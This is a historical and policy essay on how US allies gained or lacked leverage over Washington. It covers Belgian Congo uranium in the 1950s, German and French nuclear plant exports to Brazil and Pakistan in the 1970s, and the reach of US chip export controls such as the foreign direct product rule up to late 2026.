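The Belgian reply of 1 June, in the U.S. Department of State's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, argued that the price should reflect the ore's scarcity, since the deposits were limited, had no substitute and might be exhausted by the end of the current contracts. Union Minière calculated that the purchasers were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for Colorado ore than for the Congo's, so the Congo's ore would still be cheaper after a further tax of 200 francs a kilogram, about $1.80 a pound. Belgium said it would rather postpone an agreement than sign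 one that looked like economic imperialism, but again it did not threaten to withhold uranium.

The talks continued in Washington on 11 June. Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Congo, said that uranium was a Congo asset and that the colonial government had to account for it to the Congolese people. He also thought the colonial government could properly fund atomic research in Belgium, because research would make uranium more valuable. Sir Christopher Steel, for Britain, replied that such research seemed to benefit only Belgium.

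The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) also show how the United States might accept a higher tax. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, did not want to be seen agreeing to one. He thought Congress would provide the money more readily if Belgium imposed the tax and left the United States no choice. After further talks between Dean and Ryckmans, the Atomic Energy Commission approved a memorandum of understanding that combined technical assistance for Belgium with more uranium revenue for the Congo, presented in the way Belgium wanted.

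### Reactor technology in 1955

Belgium waited longer for reactor technology. Congress loosened the law in 1954, and the United States and Belgium signed an agreement on civil atomic energy on 15 June 1955. Its text, in the United Nations Treaty Series, credits Belgium with "a unique contribution to the defense of the western world". Belgium was to receive information and materials on terms as good as those for any other major uranium supplier except Canada.

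Belgian staff could help build the power reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Commission would give Belgium the information needed to design, build and run a reactor of that kind, and would sell it uranium enriched to no more than 20%. In return, the Combined Development Agency, as the purchasing body was now called, would get first option on 90% of the Congo's uranium in 1956 and 1957 and 75% from 1958 to 1960. Britain made a similar deal in November. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955) let Belgian staff help build the Calder Hall reactors. Spaak, foreign minister again, signed it for Belgium eleven years after sending the original letter.

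A US agreement with Argentina, signed six weeks after the Belgian one, gives a rough idea of what Belgium gained from its uranium. Argentina could lease fuel for research reactors containing up to six kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and would receive no classified information. Belgium could buy fuel for power reactors and receive classified reactor designs. Part of the difference may reflect Belgium's place in NATO, but the Belgian agreement explicitly ties the country's treatment to its uranium.

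Belgium's advantage did not last long. An Atomic Energy Commission briefing in the document archive of the advocacy group ICAAD compares later agreements. Switzerland and the Netherlands, neither a major uranium supplier, could each obtain up to 500 kilograms of uranium-235 for power programmes, including six kilograms in highly enriched form. Belgium could obtain eight kilograms of the highly enriched fuel, apparently to demonstrate its "preferred position".

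Belgium's new industry would also depend on the United States. The Commission would supply the enriched fuel and reprocess it after use, and Belgium guaranteed that nothing it received would go into weapons. Control over enriched fuel gave Washington influence over its allies well into the 1970s.

### New mines

Belgium's claim that its ore had no substitute was already becoming outdated when Belgium made it. The United States was paying more for Colorado ore to get more uranium and a domestic source, much as it now pays to bring chip production home from Taiwan. Belgium treated the higher American price as proof that it was being underpaid, but the price also showed how much Washington would spend to reduce its dependence on Belgium.

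In its 1953 report, also held by ICAAD, the Commission wrote that shipments from Shinkolobwe had dropped sharply since July 1952, mainly because open-pit mining had ended and the ore was getting poorer. It expected 1,700 short tons a year from the Congo for some years, about a quarter less than the 1945–51 average of roughly 2,270 tons. That average would have been most of the 3,173 tons that all sources delivered in 1952. But the Commission expected total deliveries to reach 13,100 tons a year by 1960, which would reduce the Congo's share to about 13%.

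Production grew even faster. In the year to June 1958 the United States alone received 26,357 tons, according to the Commission's figures in the ICAAD archive. American mines supplied 10,246 tons, Canada 9,459, and overseas suppliers the other 6,652. South Africa was among those overseas suppliers, so the Congo's share was certainly less than a quarter of the total. Canada soon had enough uranium to let its producers sell their surplus privately.

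South Africa extracted uranium from the ore of its gold mines. Three recovery plants were running by 1953, with nine more due within two years, and the first deliveries reached the United States in April. American and British loans helped pay for the plants, and the purchase contracts guaranteed the mines a buyer at a price based on cost. In 1957 South Africa signed its own atomic energy agreement with Washington, which led to an American research reactor and its fuel. South Africa had never been the main supplier, yet it received the same kinds of benefit as Belgium. This suggests that by the mid-1950s Washington was offering reactor technology to useful suppliers generally, and that Belgium's early dominance had brought it only modest extra benefits.

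### How much leverage Belgium had

Until about 1952 Belgium met Dylan's first condition, that the stronger power cannot easily replace the asset. The United States had other ore, but not nearly enough. By 1958 it could have replaced the Congo's uranium without much difficulty.

Belgium probably met the second condition too, at least if the dispute had stayed limited to uranium. The Congo stood to collect about $18 million in export taxes over four years, while the United States would have lost much of the material for its growing nuclear arsenal. But that arsenal also protected Belgium, so a long cut-off would have weakened Belgium's defence.

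The third condition, withstanding escalation, was the hardest for Belgium to meet. It relied on American protection and had asked for substantial American loans to develop the Congo, and Washington could have withheld either. US officials do not seem to have worried much about a uranium cut-off. In one discussion recorded by the U.S. Department of State, the ambassador to Belgium told the Atomic Energy Commission that talk of nationalising the uranium did not seriously threaten supply.

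Belgium still changed some American decisions. Washington offered money while insisting that the energy clause was not yet in force, and it later gave Belgium better reactor terms than most countries could get. These gains were real but small compared with the military value of the ore. Belgium might have done better if it had kept the right to sell elsewhere, or set a date for receiving its share of the technology, before committing its ore in 1944.

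The publisher of Jonathan Helmreich's history *Gathering rare ores* (1986) calls the American and British effort to monopolise uranium a startling case of "dollar diplomacy". The two great powers would hardly have made that effort unless they needed the ore. Supply leverage therefore did exist in the nuclear-era alliances, but it was rare, and Belgium's lasted only until the new mines opened. Belgium's control of the ore also depended on its control of the Congo, which became independent in June 1960, the last year covered by the purchase options.

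## West German and French nuclear exports against US wishes, 1975 to 1978

The United States had wanted to buy a material from Belgium, but in the 1970s it wanted to keep West Germany, France and every other supplier from selling plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with both kinds of plant, and France agreed to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. Either buyer could have used the plants to make material for nuclear weapons. Washington asked its two allies to stop, and both refused at first.

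### What West Germany got for joining the NPT

West Germany was one of the countries the NPT's drafters most wanted to bind. The Soviet Union thought a German bomb would threaten its control of Eastern Europe, and Washington thought it would upset NATO. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) describes how the West German government used this position. During the 1967 negotiations, its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, joined Brazil, India and Japan in attacking the treaty as discriminatory and asked the nuclear-armed states for more concessions. The government wanted its industry to be able to work with plutonium, and it wanted to protect the role of inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, where it had strong influence.

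Article IV of the treaty gave the industry much of what it needed. It promised members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy, and it did not exclude enrichment or reprocessing. *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014) considers this guarantee of civil use and exports the major reason West Germany signed. Brandt, by then chancellor, signed the treaty in 1969, and West Germany ratified it in May 1975.

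Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an ally promised to go without nuclear weapons in exchange for a right to nuclear trade, but the wording left the extent of that right open to dispute. According to Cleary, the United States has traditionally neither denied nor acknowledged that Article IV includes a right to make nuclear fuel. Many West German politicians had no doubt that it did. Gerhard Flämig, a Social Democratic member of parliament, argued that joining the treaty had made no sense if West Germany could not sign its agreement with Brazil.

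### The agreement with Brazil

West Germany signed the agreement with Brazil on 27 June 1975, eight weeks after ratifying the NPT. It covered up to eight power reactors over 15 years, uranium enrichment and a reprocessing plant. No developing country had bought the whole fuel cycle before. The deal was worth about 12 billion Deutschmarks and was West Germany's largest export order to that date. Cleary puts the price of the reactors at between $2 billion and $8 billion, depending on how many Brazil bought, and adds that West Germany would receive 20% of the uranium ore Brazil recovered.

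American policy helped bring about this sale. Brazil first approached the US company Westinghouse, but the US government would not let the company export enrichment or reprocessing technology. In 1974 the United States also stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium. *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* reported that Brazil cited uncertain American supplies as a reason for making the German contract the key element of its nuclear strategy. The telegram also listed "the attraction of an explosives option" among Brazil's motives.

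West Germany's nuclear industry needed foreign customers because domestic orders made up only 40% of its business and an anti-nuclear movement was growing. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government expected the Brazilian orders to create more than 100,000 jobs. William Glenn Gray's study of the dispute, on which Bandarra draws, finds that the economics and research ministries wanted to transfer more technology while the foreign office wanted more restrictions. Hilfrich shows that the foreign office was also divided. Peter Hermes, who ran its trade section, promoted the deal, while Hellmuth Roth, its disarmament specialist, called the claim that the sale served non-proliferation a "self-delusion".

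Brazil asked for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Urenco, a consortium of West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, controlled that technology, and the British and Dutch vetoed its export. West Germany instead offered its own jet-nozzle process, in which a mixture of uranium gas and a lighter gas flows round a tight curve, pushing the heavier isotope outwards. The process needed enormous amounts of electricity, and nobody had shown that it worked commercially. Hermes argued that such an inefficient method would be hard to misuse, but Bandarra points out that South Africa later used nozzle technology to make bombs.

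Brazil had not joined the NPT, so the safeguards had to come from the deal. In February 1976 West Germany, Brazil and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed that inspectors would cover the plants West Germany supplied and any others that used know-how from the deal. NPT members have to open all their civil nuclear work to inspection. West Germany had asked Brazil for the same commitment and failed to get it, so Brazil could still build uninspected plants with technology it called its own. Schmidt's claim that the agreement bound Brazil more tightly than the NPT would have is therefore hard to accept.

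### Ford and Kissinger hold back

US officials knew the terms in advance. On 21 March 1975 the West German embassy told them that Bonn intended to proceed. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé and Vest said they wanted Bonn to wait until the main nuclear suppliers had discussed common limits. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll made this request to the German ambassador four days later, but Bonn agreed only to talks.

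The State Department then tried to tighten the contract. In *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State*, it suggested that the supplier share ownership of the sensitive plants and help decide when Brazil could build them. It also wanted a limit on the level of enrichment, and German inspections to replace the IAEA's if those ever ended. Bonn accepted part of this advice. For example, German staff would help manage the enrichment project.

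President Ford and Secretary of State Kissinger did little personally to press these requests. Cleary finds that they did not raise Brazil in their meetings with Schmidt in May, July and October 1975. In June Kissinger assured Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher that the safeguards were acceptable. Kissinger expected France to take the order if West Germany dropped it. He also wanted good relations with Brazil, and *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* describes his effort to accommodate its nuclear plans.

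Washington had stronger tools, including its troops in Europe and its supply of nuclear fuel to the allies. Senator John Pastore complained that Congress had put off a proposal to withdraw the troops because it wanted to satisfy West Germany, and that West Germany had then offered Brazil the means to make a bomb. Kissinger chose not to use the troops to apply pressure. In 1976 his adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt said that coercing the allies by cutting off their nuclear fuel "would mean the death knell for NATO".

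### Carter and the blueprints

During his campaign, Jimmy Carter had promised to stop both the German and the French sales. In late November 1976 Vice President-elect Walter Mondale asked Schmidt not to carry out the Brazilian agreement before the inauguration. Schmidt agreed, which meant holding back the plant blueprints West Germany was due to send.

The new administration offered to guarantee Brazil's supply of enriched uranium so that Brazil would not need to enrich or reprocess uranium itself. Hermes, by then Bonn's chief negotiator, turned this down in Washington in February 1977. He pointed to recent delays in American deliveries and complained that the offer would compete with uranium from Urenco. Warren Christopher of the State Department warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if the blueprints went out without further consultation. The Brazilians also rejected the guarantee,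 because they thought it would leave them permanently dependent. In April the CIA judged that Brazil would almost certainly not yield to incentives, diplomatic pressure or minor sanctions.

Carter also approved a more flexible plan, which Brzezinski proposed in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. Brazil could have the German enrichment technology if both it and Argentina put off reprocessing and accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. This would have let West Germany keep much of its contract. Brzezinski wrote that Washington owed West Germany "the consideration due a close ally", particularly where major economic interests were at stake.

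Schmidt acted before the Americans had worked out the details. Carter was about to make a statement on nuclear exports and wanted German comments within 72 hours, a deadline Schmidt regarded as an ultimatum. On 31 March he told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that he would lose face before parliament and industry if he did not honour the contract. He approved the transfer of the blueprints and specified that it take place before Carter spoke on 7 April. Carter replied with a letter proposing that they suspend the debate until they could meet.

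In mid-June Bonn announced that it would license no further exports of reprocessing plants or technology. Existing contracts were exempt, so Bonn kept its largest order, from Brazil. The decision did end plans with Iran, with which West Germany had signed a very similar agreement in July 1976, according to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*. Some historians attribute the change more to French pressure than to American pressure. President Giscard d'Estaing had told Schmidt in May that France did not want to become an accomplice if the technology Brazil received had originated in France.

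Both governments were still committed to the deal in early 1978, according to the CIA's *Brazil*. But Brazil soon ran short of money and needed less electricity than it had forecast. It completed only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, which began operating in 2000. It delayed the pilot reprocessing plant indefinitely, and the jet-nozzle process never proved commercially viable. Brazil also started its own secret programme in 1978 and learned to enrich uranium without the German plants.

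### France's contract with Pakistan

France was less constrained than West Germany because it already had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. In March 1976, two months after South Korea cancelled its French contract, France was ready to sign an agreement to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant at Chashma. Pakistan had one power reactor and little civil use for plutonium. Its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had told his scientists in the early 1970s to build a bomb within three years.

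*Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* contains a letter in which Kissinger asked France to delay the sale to Pakistan, though he would have liked French help in persuading Pakistan to cancel it altogether. The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, replied that the sale followed principles the suppliers had agreed in London in 1975, and that Washington had had almost a year to raise the matter with Pakistan. In May Giscard defended the sale on American television. According to Dawn, he said there were "all possible guarantees" against military use and that this type of plant normally produced fuel for power stations.

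The United States could have threatened to withhold its secret help to the French nuclear forces, which France valued. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted a review of this programme in the spring of 1976. According to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, President Ford decided to go ahead with one part of it before the review and said they could look at future cooperation "in connection with leverage". He did not say what he would ask for in return.

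France began to change its policy that December. A new council on nuclear exports halted further sales of reprocessing plants but exempted the Pakistani contract. The Press reported in *French nuclear decision* (1976) that the council also promised fuel to every buyer of a French reactor, so that buyers would not need enrichment or reprocessing plants. Within two months French officials were telling the West Germans that they would give up the Pakistani contract too if Carter could persuade Pakistan to agree. A British file, summarised in *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), records doubts that Pakistan would agree before its election in March 1977.

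According to Hilfrich, Paris decided to stop the deal in late October 1977. French officials had begun suggesting a different process that would yield a mixed fuel, harder to use in weapons than separated plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France cancelled in mid-1978 but would not put the cancellation in writing. In American cables published by the National Security Archive (2011), French officials worry that Gaullist politicians would accuse the government of losing business.

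General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, thought American pressure had caused the cancellation and told the US ambassador that Carter "should be happy". France probably also acted for its own reasons. French diplomats had concluded that Pakistan wanted the plant only for weapons material. Unlike West Germany, France also sold reprocessing services, and it had found that reprocessing other countries' fuel at home was more profitable than selling them plants, which would turn customers into competitors.

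France stopped new sales before Carter took office, but the timing is only weak evidence for the French explanation, because Kissinger had been objecting since the spring and Carter had just won an election after promising to stop the sales. American pressure probably made the Pakistani contract a nuisance, while the new business in reprocessing services meant France would lose little by abandoning it. The role of that new business is easy to miss if one reads only American documents.

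### Fuel supply, consent rights and the 1978 Act

Washington's main leverage in response was nuclear fuel. Most Western power reactors ran on enriched uranium, and the United States had been the dominant supplier for years. It could delay deliveries or refuse new contracts, as it did in 1974. In April 1977 an American official told the European Commission that the United States would lift an embargo on uranium deliveries within six weeks, so European governments knew that supplies could be interrupted.

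Consent rights extended this power to fuel that had already left the United States. Like South Korea, many other customers needed American approval to reprocess American fuel, and they also needed it to send the fuel to another country. In one routine case, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, did not object to Spain's sending 128 used fuel assemblies to Britain for reprocessing. The United States could also refuse, and Brazilian messages from December 1975, held by the Wilson Center, discuss US opposition to a French transfer of American material to Brazil. The foreign direct product rule later extended similar control to certain foreign goods made with American technology.

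For most of this period, officials seldom set strict conditions. *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy*, an article from the late 1970s, criticised the responsible US agency for approving transfers with too little regard for proliferation risk. More fundamentally, consent rights gave Washington no control over a German-designed plant that used uranium from somewhere else. The agreement with Euratom was also weaker than most, because it did not require American consent for reprocessing inside the European Community.

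Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 to close these gaps. The Act required the president to renegotiate existing agreements, and it set conditions for future exports. Buyers without nuclear weapons would have to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities, and every buyer would need American approval to reprocess or re-export the fuel. Countries that did not accept the new terms could lose their supplies. The NRC had to check export licences against the Act's criteria.

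Schmidt called the Act "unfriendly" and a breach of law because it required changes to agreements already in force. Carter applied it leniently. Euratom received a temporary exemption from the reprocessing condition, and successive presidents renewed it until a new agreement replaced the old one in the 1990s. A State Department strategy memorandum for 1980 still ranked European and Japanese reprocessing of American-origin material among the most critical issues. The Act had strengthened Washington's legal position, but enforcing it fully against Europe would have caused the sort of rift Sonnenfeldt had feared.

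Fuel threats also encouraged customers to find other suppliers. The Netherlands learned this when it used its own veto within Urenco. In October 1976, the consortium had agreed to supply enriched uranium for Brazil's German reactors until Brazil could make its own. Two months later, the Dutch government demanded tougher conditions because it feared that Brazil might use plutonium from the reactors. According to Bandarra, it also feared American retaliation against its planned enrichment plant at Almelo.

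The partners settled in 1978 on supervised storage of the plutonium in Brazil. The Dutch had won stricter terms but had not stopped the sale. Schmidt concluded that West Germany needed its own enrichment plant and said he would not let the Dutch parliament reduce it to a "third-rate country".

### The London suppliers' group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The test convinced Washington that it needed rules for all the main exporters. Ford suggested a conference to Giscard that December. According to a summary of the memorandum of their conversation, Giscard said France would follow the NPT's rules without joining the treaty. The suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

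Each supplier feared that if it refused a sale, a competitor would make it. Hermes had refused to delay the Brazilian deal partly because he suspected that American companies would take the order, while Kissinger expected the French to do so. Ford (1976) acknowledged in a statement on nuclear policy that no single nation could control the spread of reprocessing technology. Common rules made restraint easier, because a supplier that turned down a sale could be more confident that its competitors would too.

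The group drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment and materials that its members would export only under IAEA safeguards. Its guidelines, published in 1978, also called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants but did not ban such sales, so Sauvagnargues could say in 1976 that the Pakistani contract followed the London principles. France went further than the group's rules when it halted new reprocessing sales, as did West Germany six months later.

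Washington also wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Brzezinski wrote in a memorandum, summarised in *Carter. NLC-7-27-9-2-4* (2021), that Canada already required this and that Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union supported it as a joint policy. France was the only remaining obstacle. The group did not adopt the rule until 1992.

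Suppliers could stop the sale of a complete plant to Pakistan much more easily than a long series of purchases of parts. In November 1978 the United States asked 12 governments to help keep Pakistan from finishing the Chashma plant by itself. Britain asked suppliers to control inverters, which regulate the electricity supply to centrifuges. Inverters were not on the trigger list because they had other industrial uses. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were adequate, but the National Security Archive notes that Pakistan had already bought significant equipment in West Germany. Pakistan's enrichment programme also used technology that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen in the Netherlands.

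### The limits of a seller's leverage

West Germany and France could bring a third country closer to a bomb by selling it these plants. A Brazilian weapons programme might have started an arms race with Argentina, and a Pakistani one threatened to start one with India. But the United States made its own plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so neither seller could withhold anything the American arsenal needed, whereas Belgium could have done so around 1950.

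West Germany only partly met Dylan's first condition for leverage, that the stronger power cannot replace the asset. Only West Germany could cancel its contract with Brazil, but Brazil might then have found another supplier, which reduced the value of a cancellation to the United States. The second condition, that the stronger power has more to lose, is harder to judge. West Germany risked its largest export order, while the United States risked a quarrel with a central NATO ally over a bomb that Brazil might not build for many years.

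Bonn did best on the third condition, the ability to withstand escalation. Washington could have hurt it badly by withdrawing troops or fuel, but neither Ford nor Carter was willing to go that far. Ford's officials had been much readier to threaten South Korea. West Germany's importance to NATO protected it more than its nuclear technology did. Cleary similarly concludes that the two countries' reliance on each other made American threats less credible.

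Allies used this leverage to refuse an American demand, which is easier than getting Washington to pay for something. Bonn wanted the United States to leave its contract alone, and largely succeeded. France might have been paid for giving up its contract with Pakistan. In April 1977 Carter's advisers proposed a package for Pakistan that included a French power reactor with financing, but Carter questioned why the United States should help pay for a French sale. France eventually compensated Pakistan itself. The two countries settled on 650 million francs in credits for French goods when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif visited Paris in the early 1990s, according to *Pages 238-240 from FCO 177-540* (2023).

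## How US law reaches chips and machines made by allies

US export law on chips goes further than the consent rights attached to American uranium exports in the 1970s. It can cover a machine that a European firm builds in Europe with no American parts, if the machine contains a chip made in a factory that uses American tools. The US government can therefore claim authority over many of the sales an ally might want to use as leverage.

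### Three tests for a foreign-made product

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the ways a product outside the United States can be subject to its rules. Three of these ways matter for chips and chipmaking machines.

The simplest basis for US jurisdiction is US origin. An American etching tool remains subject to US law wherever it goes, so a Dutch company that resells one to China must follow the same rules as the American manufacturer.

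The second is US content. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to US law if controlled American parts or software make up more than a certain share of its value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. For some products it is zero, so any controlled American content is enough. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a part generally counts as controlled only if it would need US authorisation to go to the product's final destination. The same machine can therefore have a higher share of controlled content when it is going to China than when it is going to Germany.

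The third test, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product is made. A product with no American content is still covered if it results directly from listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment results directly from such technology or software. Each version of the rule applies only to certain products, and only for certain buyers, uses or destinations.

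When a product is subject to US law, the seller has to check whether it needs a licence for that buyer and country. Often it doesn't, and the sale can go ahead without one.

### A machine with 8% American content

Suppose a manufacturer in an allied country sells a lithography machine to a Chinese chip factory for $50 million. The machine contains $4 million of controlled American parts, or 8% of its value. Under the 25% threshold that normally applies to China, those parts could be worth up to $12.5 million before the machine became subject to US law.

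When the threshold is zero, any American content brings a foreign-made machine under US export rules. BIS applies a zero threshold to certain DUV machines, of a kind ASML makes, when the buyer will use them to produce advanced chips, unless the exporting country already controls the same machines. It also applies a zero threshold to a list of advanced tools going to China if they contain a listed American chip.

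The manufacturer might respond by replacing all $4 million of American parts with European ones. The machine would then meet even a zero threshold for American content, but the foreign direct product rule does not depend on percentages. If the machine still has a controller chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with an American etching tool, it can remain subject to US law.

| Test | With $4 million of controlled US parts | With no US parts |
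|---|---|---|
| 25% threshold | Not covered | Not covered |
| Zero threshold | Covered | Not covered |
| Foreign direct product rule | Covered | Covered if a chip inside came from a plant using listed US tools |

In practice, almost every machine fails the last test. BIS concluded in 2024 that American tools were so common in chip factories that sellers should presume any chip was made with at least one. A seller whose machine contains a chip has to resolve that "red flag" before shipping.

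### Huawei and TSMC in 2020

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but for most of its history it was narrow and few companies took much notice of it. That changed because of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes such listings as typical of the first Trump administration, which mostly targeted individual firms.

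The listing did not stop TSMC from making Huawei's most advanced chips, because TSMC made them in Taiwan and had calculated that their American content was below the 25% threshold. In May 2020, BIS therefore extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed and that a foreign foundry made with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments in mid-September, when a grace period ended.

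Huawei could still buy chips that other companies designed, so in August BIS widened the rule to cover nearly any transaction in which Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or end user. Huawei's phone business collapsed soon afterwards.

This is the clearest example of the rule's power over an allied company. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer and had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019, yet TSMC gave up the business without a public fight. Chips were scarce and other customers wanted the capacity, which made the loss easier to absorb. TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020, so the case is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to an order that cost it money for years.

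### From one company to whole categories

BIS soon applied the same method to Russia and Belarus. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, it announced versions of the rule for both countries less than 24 hours after Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The rules for Russia exempted countries that imposed similar controls of their own. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but Washington added it within weeks, after it tightened its controls.

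In October 2022, BIS applied the rule to advanced AI chips and supercomputers destined for China. Manufacturers outside the United States made many of these chips, so a ban on American exports alone would not have covered them. The rule no longer applied only to listed buyers. A year later, BIS required licences for AI chips going to many more countries because it feared that Chinese companies would obtain them through intermediaries.

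In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the approach to chipmaking equipment. BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that relied on American technology. One new rule covered specified advanced tools going to any buyer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A second covered a wider range of tools bought by certain Chinese companies on the Entity List.

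The same document restricted HBM, which BIS described as necessary for advanced AI models. BIS put HBM in the same control category as AI processors, so the foreign direct product rule for processors could also cover memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### The exempt allies

The new equipment rules largely exempted a list of allied countries that included the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and most of the rest of Europe, but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS explained that the listed governments belonged to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and had the authority to control the key equipment themselves.

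Wassenaar membership can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is also a member. Washington had spent two years persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls, and applying the American rule to them anyway would have made that cooperation look pointless. Japan added advanced lithography and other tools to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added the same class of equipment in September 2024, three months before the American rule.

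A country outside the list could still avoid the licence requirement for the specified advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls. The rules on Russia had worked in much the same way for South Korea. In both cases, an ally that wrote a restriction like the American one into its own law got a modest reward, since it was only relieved of a burden the United States had created.

The exemptions did not cover HBM, so South Korea's memory makers needed American licences to sell it to China. A Dutch company could ship many machines there with only a Dutch licence.

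Exempting allies also left gaps. *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that allied controls are generally narrower than American ones. Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List, and the Dutch controls covered only a few products. Some members of Congress want to close these gaps through the MATCH Act, a bill that would give allies a deadline to align their controls.

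### The rules in December 2026

The most recent large change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them abroad. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power, and the rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

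The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company and the seller meets reporting requirements. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Lax enforcement could therefore hurt an ally's industries that have nothing to do with chips.

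Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of showing this for chips designed by companies in certain countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (Lee, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging firms.

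BIS used the same document to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also contained a foreign direct product rule for AI models. The weights of certain advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training) would have been subject to US law if a foreign data centre had produced them on controlled chips. An ally that trained its own frontier model at home could therefore have needed American permission to send it abroad.

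The US no longer makes that claim over models, but it still claims jurisdiction over chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule for advanced chips. An Nvidia processor made in Taiwan and sold to France is subject to US law, even though the sale does not currently need a licence. BIS could impose a licence requirement quickly, since the November rule took effect the day it was published.

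The rules can loosen quickly too. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the change that November, during a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Allied companies have to plan around American controls that depend partly on US negotiations with China.

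### Why allied companies comply

TSMC can't ignore US legal claims over its factories in Taiwan because it depends on American suppliers at several steps. Its customers design their chips with American software. Its plants use deposition and etching tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research, and inspection tools from KLA. Companies outside the US make alternatives to some of these products, but a foundry would need years to rebuild its production around them, and might not be able to for the most advanced chips.

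The dependence continues after a sale, so a cut-off can affect tools and software a company already has. Chipmaking tools need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. The October 2022 rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, whoever employed them, and US toolmakers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days. Users of design software often have to renew their licences. In December 2024, BIS clarified that the digital keys that unlock or renew such software fall under the same controls as the software itself.

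In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives that Seagate had made abroad. BIS considered the drives subject to the Huawei rule. Seagate runs its business from California, so it could hardly refuse to pay. A foreign company with less American business has less to lose from a fine, but BIS can put it on the Entity List and cut it off from its suppliers.

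Enforcement is harder in allied countries. Under the regulations, BIS officials working abroad must act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. An ally that didn't want to help could make it difficult to establish what a company had shipped and to whom.

Allies could, in principle, write such rules too. Under its own direct product rule, the Netherlands could claim authority over Nvidia's best processors because TSMC makes them with ASML's machines. Tech Policy Press is right that the Dutch government has no tool to match the American one, but enforcing such a rule would be a bigger obstacle than the legal idea behind it. The Netherlands would have to threaten the world's chipmakers with the loss of ASML's machines and servicing, while ASML itself depends on American parts.

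### What the rules cannot do

Export law lets a government permit or forbid a sale, but not require one. BIS can forbid ASML to sell to a Chinese factory, and it can stop American companies from supplying ASML. It cannot use a licence to make ASML or TSMC serve an American customer, and neither can the Dutch government in ASML's case.

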